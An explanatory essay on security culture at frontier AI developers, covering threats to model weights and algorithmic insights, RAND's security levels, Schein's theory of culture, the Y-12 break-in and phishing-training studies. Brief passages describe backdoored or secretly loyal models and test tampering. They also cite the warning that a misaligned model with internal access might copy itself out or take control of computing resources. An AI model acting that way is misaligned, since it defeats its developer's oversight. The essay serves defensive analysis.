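# Cybersecurity culture at frontier AI developers: what it means and how it bears on AI safety

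## What frontier AI developers have to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Like other technology firms, it needs cybersecurity, which is the protection of systems and information against theft, leaks, damage and misuse. This protection depends partly on devices and programs and partly on people, for instance on whether an engineer reports a lost laptop or a manager lets a deadline override a rule. An organisation's cybersecurity culture, or security culture for short, consists of the shared beliefs, priorities and habits that shape how its people treat this protection. How much that culture matters at an AI developer depends first on what the company could lose and who is trying to take it.

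### The assets

Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, have drawn the most attention. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them because they condense everything that went into a model, including computing power that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves avoid that expense. To run the model, they need its architecture (its structure before training), which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). They also escape the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights.

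A saboteur wants to change a model's weights rather than copy them. *AI Integrity* (2026) discusses two forms of this: backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a chosen trigger, and secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves someone other than its developer and users. If the developer doesn't notice the change, it will deliver the altered model to its customers.

An outsider can sometimes copy a model without obtaining its file, by using its answers to train another model. This is called distillation, and it trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole (2026) warned that distillation transfers the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. Distillation also has many legitimate uses, which makes hostile distillation harder to identify.

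Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. Some fit into a few lines of code. A thief can use a stolen model at once, but a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. However, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observed in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that only a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers can exploit such an insight.

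Source code contains working versions of many of these insights, along with the software that trains the models, serves them to customers and protects them. Thieves can search a stolen copy for weaknesses. A saboteur with permission to change the code could plant a flaw in the training process or the access controls. The saboteur may not have to enter the company, because developers build on code that other people write. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, includes those outside libraries and the servers that host them among a developer's security concerns.

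Unreleased models can be more dangerous than anything on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from about May 2026, lists the kinds that companies keep for internal use. "Helpful-only" models lack the usual safeguards, so that researchers can measure what the model can do. "Model organisms" are models that researchers have trained to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Other internal models have access to the systems on which the company trains and runs its AI. A thief who took a helpful-only model would have no safeguards to remove, and an intruder who gained control of a model with internal access could use it against the company.

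Test environments are the computer systems where developers examine a model before release, often by testing those same unguarded versions. Someone who stole the test material could train a model to pass the tests. Tampering with the results could make a dangerous model look harmless, so the developer would decide whether to release it based on false evidence.

User data includes account details, conversations and the documents customers upload. Thieves can use it, like other stolen data, for fraud, blackmail and commercial espionage, but people also tell chatbots things they would not put into an ordinary web form.

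### The attackers

Most attacks on any company are untargeted. The attackers send the same fraudulent email to thousands of addresses and wait for replies. Organised groups, the next level of threat, choose their victims, but they do not always need advanced tools. Ladish's example is Lapsus$, a loose group that he only half-jokingly described as teenagers. In 2022 it stole source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords from the chip designer Nvidia, having first gained access by deceiving people, which is known as social engineering.

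States have more patience and far more money. Ladish recounted that when Chinese state actors wanted the designs of the American F-35 fighter, they went after the less secure companies among its many contractors and worked their way onward from there. The strongest states also collect "zero-days", software flaws that the maker has not yet found and so has not fixed. As a rule of thumb, Ladish says, an advanced state can break into almost any target, but each attempt takes a lot of resources, so it has to choose. He expects the leading AI companies to be high on the list. This is hard to check from public information, since many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

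Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI Security Priorities*, from interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, that no company can meet threats from states alone. Several of these authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers. The view that companies would probably need government help against the strongest states had also appeared in RAND's 2024 report and Ladish's talk. Neither is independent support, because Dan Lahav and Sella Nevo co-wrote both *AI Security Priorities* and the RAND report, and Ladish said that talking to them had influenced his thinking a lot.

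AI is changing what attackers can do. According to Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI developers, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to stealing data. AI has also helped criminals with little skill produce and sell ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays). Any ranking of attackers by headcount and budget is therefore likely to become outdated quickly.

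### Insiders

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access causes harm, by intent, under pressure or by mistake.

A malicious insider intends to cause harm. This may be a disgruntled engineer who copies files for a competitor, or someone who applied for the job in order to steal, which RAND calls "candidate placement". A coerced insider acts under threat. Such threats rely on private information, and states have collected a lot of it. In one theft that Ladish described, Chinese state actors took 22 million US government personnel records. The US security clearance form asks for most of what a blackmailer would want to know, including debts, past relationships and foreign contacts.

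Careless insiders expose secrets without meaning harm, for example by leaving a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine or explaining a training method to a friend at a party. Carelessness matters because it lowers the skill an attacker needs. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems.

Thiergart would add the AI model itself. A capable model that works inside the company's systems also has legitimate access, and if its aims differ from its developer's, it might try to copy itself out or take control of computing resources.

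### Technical controls

A technical control is a device, program or configuration that prevents, detects or limits a breach. The simplest is access restriction, in which a computer checks that a person is on a list of allowed users before opening a file for them. Security staff try to keep that list short and give each person on it only the access their work requires, a principle called least privilege.

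Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a small physical key plugged into the computer, so a thief who has tricked someone out of a password still cannot log in. Logging records who did what and when. It does not block intruders, but it lets the security team notice when an account starts copying enormous files at three in the morning, and work out afterwards what the intruder took.

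None of this is specific to AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices recommends all three and draws most of its advice from conventional cybersecurity.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

For a 2024 report, RAND tried to work out which controls would stop which attackers. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched the public record for real cases. It identified 38 distinct ways to get at the weights, called attack vectors, in nine categories. Many are mundane, such as exploiting a flaw when the victim has not installed the available fix. One requires only a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the device it is plugged into. Others involve bribery, extortion, picking up the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, armed break-in and, in the most extreme case, military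 takeover.

The researchers then defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with ordinary protection. By the experts' estimates, eight vectors were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for the two stronger ones. The researchers used these scores and further rounds of consultation to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker class of the same number. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it and generally adds those that block attacks its attacker class could carry out but weaker classes could not.

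| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Effort roughly comparable to | One example measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on employees' own devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with few resources but good access | Authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
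| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. An organisation at SL2 has therefore not prepared for threats from its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

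Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company that patches its software perfectly can still lose the weights through a forgotten copy or a bribed employee. Partly for this reason, the lists of measures go beyond technical controls. The measures for SL2 already include having management promote "a security mindset".

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. For example, some insisted that a developer cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

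The levels also deal almost entirely with the theft of weights. Sabotage needs a separate scale, and *AI Integrity* proposes that the US standards agency NIST write one, modelled on RAND's, as a voluntary standard.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and thought that some of the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. Work on them has begun. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for data centres. But a standard is still some way from a working system, and *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web page for the project that Thiergart co-leads, acknowledges that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5.

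### Where developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from about May 2026, gives the newest public estimate, rating the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. A few measures go further. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also reported limiting the rate at which data can leave its network, though not yet through hardware, which SL4 requires. If the estimate is right, these companies can probably hold off criminal groups and disloyal employees, but not a state agency that assigns a hundred people to the job for a year.

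Earlier estimates were lower. In February 2024 Ladish made what he called an informed guess that most developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. On 30 May 2025 Thiergart thought that most were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps some SL4 work at the most advanced, and that some were "at a much lower security point". The three estimates suggest slow improvement over time, but they come from different people and none is the result of an audit. Thiergart said that developers do not publish their level. An industry-wide figure also doesn't show which developers are less secure than most, and a thief who doesn't much care whose frontier model they steal will start with those.

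## What a cybersecurity culture is

Official definitions of cybersecurity culture differ. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists employees' attitudes and beliefs, while its British counterpart describes what a whole workforce regards as normal. Both definitions draw partly on a general theory of organisational culture by Edgar Schein, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

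### Schein's three layers

Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divided any group's culture into three levels, according to how easily an outsider can see them.

Artefacts are whatever a visitor can see, hear or feel, such as the building, the way people dress and talk, the organisation chart, the published list of values and the staff's observable behaviour. At an AI developer, they include the badge readers, the security policy and the record of who attended training. Artefacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein's example is pyramids, which the Egyptians built as tombs and the Maya built as both temples and tombs. Similarly, a visitor who sees a locked server room can't tell whether the staff value the lock or prop the door open after hours.

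Espoused beliefs and values are what members of the group say they believe. People may act on these beliefs and values, or they may only aspire to them. Hewlett-Packard promoted consensus and teamwork as "The HP Way", but engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

Basic underlying assumptions are beliefs so familiar that the group no longer notices it holds them. Schein considered them the essence of culture. Members don't debate them and tend to dismiss anyone who doesn't share them as foreign or crazy.

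An assumption starts as one person's proposal. In Schein's example, sales fall at a young business and a manager says the company must advertise more. Her colleagues hear this as her opinion. If they try it and sales recover, they begin to share the belief, and after enough successes they forget that anyone doubted it.

Security is hard to learn by trial and error. A company that restricts access to its model weights sees no breach, but it probably would have seen none that month without the restriction. An engineer who gets around the restriction, however, notices finishing an afternoon early. A group that learns only from such results is therefore likely to learn to bypass the restriction. When a group cannot test a belief, Schein thought its members could still confirm it for one another, as they do with moral and religious beliefs, but he warned that such agreement is not automatic. This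 may be one reason security agencies emphasize leaders so much.

Schein's earlier article *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review) formally defines an organisation's culture as the pattern of basic assumptions that a group has developed while learning to cope with its problems. These assumptions have worked well enough that members consider them valid and teach them to newcomers as the correct way to "perceive, think, and feel" about those problems.

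In this sense, a group has a strong culture if its membership is stable and its members share a long, intense history. Very young companies and companies that keep losing key executives have weak cultures. Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, has had little time to form a strong one, although its eventful few years may partly make up for that. Schein doubted that strong cultures are always more effective, and thought it mattered more whether a culture's assumptions suited the group's problems. One company can also contain several cultures, because engineers, scientists and managers bring assumptions from their own professions.

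The same article distinguishes habits that solve a problem from habits that relieve anxiety. People drop a solution once it visibly stops working, but they rarely drop a habit that relieves anxiety, because they don't want to find out whether the danger is still there. For example, a company could keep making staff change their passwords every month long after its security team stopped believing this helped.

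### The official definitions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its approach to security culture on Schein's model. Its guide, *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008), is for governments and nuclear operators, so it also covers guards, doors and radioactive material. Hungary's nuclear regulator, HAEA, refers to the IAEA guide in its own guideline, *Security culture*, which divides the subject into beliefs and attitudes, principles for guiding decisions and behaviour, management systems, and behaviour. The beliefs roughly match Schein's assumptions and the principles match his espoused values, while a visitor could observe the management systems and behaviour. The IAEA's model is far more detailed than Schein's, and *Cultivating Vigilance Culture* (Kader Ibrahim and Naz, 2024) counts 30 characteristics in it, with 120 indicators to illustrate them.

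ENISA's *Cyber Security Culture in organisations* (2017) is guidance for organisations of any size or industry. It was written partly in recognition that campaigns to raise awareness of threats did not protect organisations well enough on their own.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024, is a voluntary list of security outcomes. It makes an organisation's leaders accountable for cybersecurity risk and for fostering a culture that is "risk-aware, ethical, and continually improving", but it doesn't define that culture.

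The newest definition, in the NCSC's *Cyber security culture principles*, dates from June 2025 and comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

| Author | What the culture consists of | Whose culture it is | Can it be a bad one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schein | Basic assumptions that have worked and that members teach to newcomers | A group with a shared history | Yes |
| IAEA, 2008 | Characteristics, attitudes and behaviour that support and enhance nuclear security | Individuals, organisations and institutions | Not if one takes the wording literally |
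| ENISA, 2017 | Knowledge, beliefs, perceptions, attitudes, assumptions, norms and values, and how they appear in behaviour with information technology | "People" in organisations | Yes |
| NIST, 2024 | No definition, only three desired qualities | The organisation, with its leaders accountable | Yes |
| NCSC, 2025 | A "collective understanding of what is normal and valued" at work with respect to cyber security | The workforce as a whole | Yes |

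Under the IAEA's definition, a nuclear security culture cannot be bad, because attitudes that weaken security are not a means of supporting it. A page on the IAEA website uses the same words to define a "strong" security culture, which makes more sense. The agency has also added "sustain" to the definition since 2008. According to the IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, the culture must now "support, enhance and sustain" nuclear security, so brief enthusiasm after an inspection would not be enough.

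ENISA and the NCSC differ in a more practical way. Suppose every engineer on a team privately disapproves of sharing passwords but does it anyway because everyone else seems to think it's fine. ENISA's list includes both the engineers' good attitudes and their bad norms, and doesn't rank them. Under the NCSC's definition, sharing passwords is clearly part of the culture because it is normal on this team, and a survey of private opinions would miss it. *Profiling the organizational Cybersecurity culture*, a paper from a research group at MIT, similarly includes the "unwritten rules" that employees follow in their daily work.

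The IAEA's account of security culture is the broadest because it includes the state, which assesses the threat and sets the legal framework. ENISA and the NCSC are concerned with what happens inside an organisation.

The short definition of a security culture as shared beliefs, priorities and habits combines elements of all of these. The word "shared" rules out a devoted security chief with indifferent colleagues. Like the NCSC's definition, this one is neutral, so it allows for a company to have a bad security culture rather than just too little of a good one.

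None of these definitions was specific to AI. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) listed information security practices and safety culture as separate kinds of evidence that AI developers could give to regulators, but it did not define a security culture.

### What a good one looks like at an AI developer

The agencies define cybersecurity culture briefly and describe most of what they expect from a good one in the accompanying advice. That advice overlaps on four points, though the agencies agree more closely on some than on others.

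People in a good security culture believe that the threat is real. The IAEA wants managers to ensure their staff understand that "a credible threat exists", NIST wants a risk-aware culture, and ENISA expects a good culture to improve people's perception of risk. But believing in the threat may not change behaviour much by itself. ENISA's *Behavioural aspects of cybersecurity*, a review of models of how people behave, found evidence that making secure behaviour easier worked better than relying on threat awareness or punishment.

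At an AI developer, this belief might show in a researcher who is offered access to a model's full weights but asks for less, because her experiment needs only the model's answers. She understands that someone could steal her account or threaten her, and that an attacker would gain less by doing so if she had less access. An observer should be careful with this sign, as with any artefact, because the researcher may only have wanted to avoid the paperwork.

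The agencies also expect leaders to support security when it interferes with other work, but they disagree about how often it should. According to the IAEA, an operator's policy should make clear that security has high priority, "even overriding operational demands". When safety, security and operations conflict, senior managers decide by weighing the overall risk. ENISA is more concerned about rules that force employees to choose between complying and doing their jobs. In its one-page diagram *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025), the NCSC says that security measures should "help rather than hinder". Computer Weekly's *NCSC sets out how to build cyber safe cultures* describes the kind of mistake the NCSC wants to prevent, in which a security team blocks an outside tool that people rely on without first providing another.

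The stakes probably explain part of this disagreement, since the IAEA is thinking of nuclear weapons and the other two mostly of ordinary businesses. A frontier AI developer can follow the NCSC's advice for everyday friction, for instance by making the secure way to run an experiment the quickest. But good design cannot remove every delay. If the security team finds an unexplained copy of the weights on the day before a launch, an executive has to decide whether to postpone it, and either decision shows the staff what the company's priorities are. Smaller choices also show this, such as whether the chief executive uses the same physical login key as everyone else.

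Employees with good security habits keep to them even when nobody is watching. ENISA wants security to become part of an employee's "job, habits and conduct", and contrasts this with attempts to coerce people into secure behaviour. The NCSC makes the same point in terms of social norms. In the example Computer Weekly reports, employees take confidential files home on a USB stick. Telling them to stop achieves little if they do it because of pressure to work in the evenings and at weekends, so leaders have to deal with that pressure.

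The equivalent at an AI developer might be an engineer working alone at night who could finish sooner by moving a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from partway through training) to a faster but less protected machine. The log might go unread for months. If she considers moving the checkpoint and decides against it, she is following a rule. The rule has become what Schein would call an assumption when the idea doesn't occur to her.

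Some of these habits concern other people's behaviour. According to guidance from UK Government Security, a good culture makes it harder for malicious insiders to act and gives more chances to spot a problem early. At an AI company, that could mean asking a colleague why he needs a dataset from a project he has left, and not taking offence when he asks a similar question.

Finally, people report mistakes quickly. The NCSC wants them to do so without fear, and wants investigators to look for lessons and never punish an innocent mistake. The IAEA expects an immediate response to threats and incidents, but would restrict communication to authorised people who need to know. Together, these suggest that an engineer who accidentally publishes a secret access key should tell the security team within minutes, so that they can replace it before most thieves find it. If she is afraid and waits a week,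 a thief could use the key in the meantime. Telling the whole company would also show any malicious insider where to look.

### Three hard cases

Visible behaviour is only evidence of what people assume. In *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security*, the post that launched the NCSC's principles, Kate R conceded that the security profession is still learning how to approach culture, and asked specialists to help it get beyond visible behaviour to more fundamental factors. She also wrote that NCSC research closely links people's ability to support security to the health of the culture around them, though the post gives no figures. The difficulty of judging culture from behaviour is easiest to see in companies whose records look better than their culture, or whose work no longer depends mainly on people.

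#### Full training attendance and shared passwords

A company may have every employee complete the annual security course while its teams routinely share passwords. The attendance record is an artefact, and the course presents the company's espoused values. The password sharing is also an artefact, but it fits the company's underlying assumptions better than the attendance record does, because people do it every day and nobody finds it strange. This company has a bad security culture by the NCSC's definition, rather than no security culture.

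Such companies are probably not rare. KnowBe4's survey *UK Cybersecurity Practices at Work* found that sharing login details remained prevalent among employees despite training. A quarter did not consistently follow security advice, because they forgot it or found it complex or inconvenient, and a third bypassed security procedures for efficiency. KnowBe4 has an interest in how people read these numbers, since it sells security training and its recommendations include broader training.

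More training would not help if people already know a security rule and break it for another reason. Suppose researchers share a password because official access to a computing cluster takes nine days. The company could remove most of the temptation by granting access in an hour. Until then, the sharing also weakens its technical controls, because the company can no longer tell from its logs which person used an account to copy a file.

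#### No reported incidents

A company may have no reported incidents because its cybersecurity culture is excellent or because its employees are afraid to report them.

If a large company receives few security reports, the more likely explanation is that staff are not reporting what they see. Untargeted attacks reach almost everyone, so a workforce of several thousand should produce a steady flow of reports about suspicious emails, as well as lost badges and files sent to the wrong person. According to EMCRC, a regional cyber resilience centre in England, 39% of UK office workers said they would not tell their cyber team if they suspected an attack, often because they feared blame or other consequences. They may behave differently in a real attack, but even if only half that share stayed silent, many warnings would go unreported.

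The company may also define "incident" so narrowly that a lost badge doesn't count. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at reports of minor incidents and at how the company treated the last person who made one. If it thanked her and her colleagues know it, a low number of serious incidents is more believable. Even then, the number would be weak evidence about the strongest attackers, since employees can't report an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

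#### AI agents that write most of the code

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task, such as finding and fixing a software bug, with little supervision. At a developer where agents write most of the code, agents rather than people take many of the actions that affect security. This raises the question of whether an agent can belong to the developer's security culture.

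Schein's article in MIT Sloan Management Review sets three conditions for a group that can have a culture. Its members must have been together long enough to share significant problems, had opportunities to solve them and observe the effects, and taken in new members. Schein specified "a set of people", which would exclude AI agents, but he wrote long before anyone worked alongside one, so the conditions are worth testing without requiring that every member be a person.

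An agent that starts every task with no record of the last one has no history to share. Its developer can give it a file of notes from earlier tasks. The agent can then learn from the notes that a fix it tried in an earlier session broke something, and avoid repeating it. New copies of the agent can start with the same notes. This looks a little like a group learning from experience. However, Schein treated the decision to pass something on as an important test of whether a group really shares it. If an employee chooses what goes into the new agent's instructions, that decision reflects the employee's convictions rather than the agent's.

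The agencies' definitions offer limited support for including AI agents. ENISA's refers to people. The NCSC's requires an understanding of what is "valued", and whether an AI system values anything is disputed. The IAEA's includes behaviour, which agents have, but attributes it to individuals, organisations and institutions.

It seems better to treat the agent as an artefact, a category in which Schein placed a group's technology and products. If an agent can read and change all of a company's code because nobody took the time to narrow its permissions, that is evidence of what the people around it take for granted. The culture belongs to the people who grant the agent its access, write its instructions and review its output. The same questions apply to them as to anyone else, such as whether a reviewer reads each change before approving it, and whether she speaks up when a change she approved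 turns out to have opened a security hole. Fear of blame can discourage her from doing so, but whether an agent reports its own errors depends on how its developer has trained and instructed it.

This view could mislead a company into studying only its staff. People pick up norms from what surrounds them at work, and an engineer who sees agents write passwords into code every day may come to consider it normal. Agents can therefore shape a culture without belonging to it, and they can also be insider threats, as Thiergart's warning about models with legitimate access implies.

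If agents also review one another's code, people may be left to decide only what the agents can access, what they must not do and when a person has to check their work. The culture then covers fewer people, but each person's careless habits affect far more code.

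## How culture differs from technical controls

A technical control limits what people can do or records what they did, regardless of what they believe about security. Security culture shapes which controls a company buys and whether its staff follow them, bypass them, or repair them when they break.

If a company replaced its entire staff overnight with equally skilled strangers, its login checks, locked doors and limits on copying files would still work the next morning. But the habit of telling the security team about odd emails would be gone, as would any shared sense that reviewers should read code before approving it. If the company instead kept its staff and lost its equipment, the habits would survive but most of the protection would not.

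Written rules are separate from both technical controls and culture, and need at least one of them to take effect. A rule against sending passwords by chat stops nobody until a filter blocks the messages or staff come to find them strange. Many measures need both a technical control and a habit. Under the two-person rule, for example, software can refuse a sensitive action until two authorised people approve it, but it can't detect whether the second person checked the request before approving it.

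Technical controls depend on culture when somebody has to decide to pay for them, and also afterwards, because some faults prompt no complaints and someone has to check for them. If a broken access restriction locks everyone out, engineers complain within minutes because they can't work, but if it lets everyone in, it inconveniences nobody and may stay broken until an employee looks for the fault or a thief finds it.

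Culture also depends on controls. Guards learn to ignore an alarm that goes off every night for no reason, while a button for reporting suspicious emails can make reporting easy enough to become a habit. Controls also limit the damage when good habits lapse. A tired engineer can't leave a copy of the model weights on her laptop if the system blocks the download.

### The break-in at Y-12

Both kinds of dependence mattered in a break-in at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences, reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium, defaced it and hammered on its wall. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and was reputed to be one of the most secure facilities in the United States.

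The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), completed within about a month, reconstructs the night of the breach. Because the case involves guards and fences, it is strictly one of nuclear security culture. It is useful here because the report records both the condition of the equipment and what people did with it.

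| Control | Condition that night | How people treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms around the building | Working, and several went off | One officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside |
| Fixed camera covering the point of entry | Out of service for about six months | The site gave cameras a priority that allowed repairs to wait |
| Movable camera | Working, and it showed the trespassers | An officer used it against policy and missed the people on the screen |
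| A detection feature that the investigators left unnamed | Not working, nobody knew for how long | Routine tests checked only that the device was sending a signal |
| Encrypted radio | Required as the main channel | Both responding officers got their orders by mobile phone |
| Extra barrier to slow intruders | Never installed | Planners dropped it during construction |

Security staff knew immediately that alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work because, they said, workers often arrived at night without notice. Site officials confirmed that people worked at night but said the guard force helped approve the work, and the investigators could not reconcile the two accounts. The first officer to arrive didn't notice the trespassers until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

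A history of false alarms may help explain this. A senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency responsible for Y-12, thought false alarms and too many "compensatory measures" may have made the guards complacent. A compensatory measure is a substitute for broken equipment, such as sending an officer to look at an area that a broken camera used to cover.

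The Energy Department required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 classed its cameras, including the broken one, only as "security significant". Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical. Federal officials at Y-12 told the investigators that, under NNSA's system for supervising contractors, they could not press for repairs as long as a compensatory measure was in place. Y-12 was relying on officers to make up for broken equipment, but the guard contractor had ended nightly interior patrols and reduced roving ones after NNSA told the site to plan for less security funding.

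Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of all degraded equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the outages. NNSA headquarters received quarterly reports that were more favorable because they relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General had already found in 2004 that two guards had seen the scenarios of a performance test in advance, and in 2005 that guards had signed attendance sheets for training they had not received.

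Whether all this amounts to a bad culture is debatable. The inspector general attributed that view only to "some observers", and himself described unjustified confidence that may have led to complacency. Money and contracts explain a good deal of what happened. One company maintained the cameras while another, under a separate contract, employed the guards, and the maintenance workers were also busy installing an $85 million security upgrade. But a shortage of money doesn't explain the silenced alarm, because someone could have looked out of the window at no expense.

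After the break-in, officials reclassified the cameras as critical within 24 hours and began the repairs. One repaired camera failed again within days. Y-12 also took steps to reduce false alarms and started adding barriers. NNSA put the guard force under the site's main contractor, while ordering that contractor to explain why it should keep its contract. The guard company dropped a plan to cut 70 jobs, but the officer who had met the trespassers lost his job. The watchdog group POGO complained in its article *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he alone had to answer for the failure, although he had apprehended the intruders.

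It was harder to tell whether the guards' habits had improved. On 29 August a federal inspector noticed a copy of a test in a guard company's patrol vehicle. Guards were due to take the test the next day, and officials suspended testing to rewrite it, according to a later special report by the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. The test and its answers had reached many of the company's employees, including captains and lieutenants. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that investigators found no evidence that the company had tried to cheat, but doubted the credibility of the contractors who testified that nobody had intended to cheat.

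### Secrets small enough to say aloud

An algorithmic insight can leave a company through a conversation, whereas the uranium at Y-12 could not have been taken that way. This is the main reason the July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focuses so much on people.

The researchers consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and the rest remotely. The experts judged which of RAND's five classes of attacker could carry out each kind of attack, and whether defences could stop it. The researchers combined these yes-or-no judgements into scores from one to five. They compared the attackers' scores with the defences' to see where a draft security level was too weak or stricter than necessary. They also held eight interviews and searched the literature for documented cases of espionage.

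The result is a catalogue of 44 attack vectors. It carries over the 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and adds six:

- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later passes secrets on

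A model's weights are too large a file to fit into a photograph or a chat, but an insight might leak that way. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

The experts rated human intelligence threats, which are attempts to get secrets from or through people, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the strongest states. These threats include bribery, extortion, seduction and elicitation, in which the attacker steers a friendly conversation towards the secret without the employee realising. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that researchers are easy to approach in this way because their profession values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer regards as secret. An amateur with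 no tradecraft may also learn a secret by overhearing a researcher in a public place.

According to the study, employees who let something slip in casual conversation, at a conference or at a social event are "major risks that technical controls alone cannot address". Data-loss-prevention software can stop an employee from emailing a design document to a friend, and other programs can block screenshots or copying to a USB stick, but none of them can stop her from describing the design to the friend over dinner.

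A control can, however, reduce how much the employee knows in the first place. The study's central recommendation is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires. At the second of the study's five levels, this is still a habit. Managers share sensitive results only with the teams that need them, and the researchers ask companies to "establish a culture" in which anyone who wants to share more widely has to justify it. At the third level, software checks each person against a list before opening a compartment's files, and at the fourth, the operating system itself keeps the compartments apart. A practice that begins as culture can become a control, although the employee must still keep quiet about her own compartment.

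These ratings are estimates of what attackers could do, not counts of what they have done. Only three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks, and only one in AI research. The participants also disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the loss of productivity and collaboration. But the narrower claim about careless talk hardly depends on the ratings, because access restrictions don't apply to what an employee has already memorised.

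### Could good design replace good habits?

A skeptic of security culture could argue that a well-designed system shouldn't depend on anyone's habits. Hardware security keys are the best example. The response a key sends to a website works only for that site's real address, so an employee fooled by a fake login page still gives it nothing that opens the real account.

Google began requiring employees to use physical security keys in early 2017. In 2018 it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had seen no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees since then. This claim is Google's own and would not include takeovers that nobody noticed. Still, the result is impressive for a control that does not require employees to get better at spotting fraud.

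Attempts to improve people's judgement have done much worse. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 randomly chosen employees of a Swiss company for 15 months, during which the company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. When employees in one half of the group fell for an email, they saw a training page that explained their mistake and offered tips, a video and quizzes. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the half that saw no training page. They also took more dangerous actions, such as typing a password into the fake site (2,730 compared with 2,155).

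One possible reason is that the page gave employees a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. Reading the page was also optional, and compulsory training might work better.

In the same trial, a one-line warning that the email program showed above the email worked far better than the training page. Among three groups of nearly equal size, the group without warnings clicked 3,964 times and the group with the one-line warning clicked 1,427 times. A longer warning that gave reasons was not significantly better. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the company put these warnings only on its fake emails and employees could have learned that a warning meant a test.

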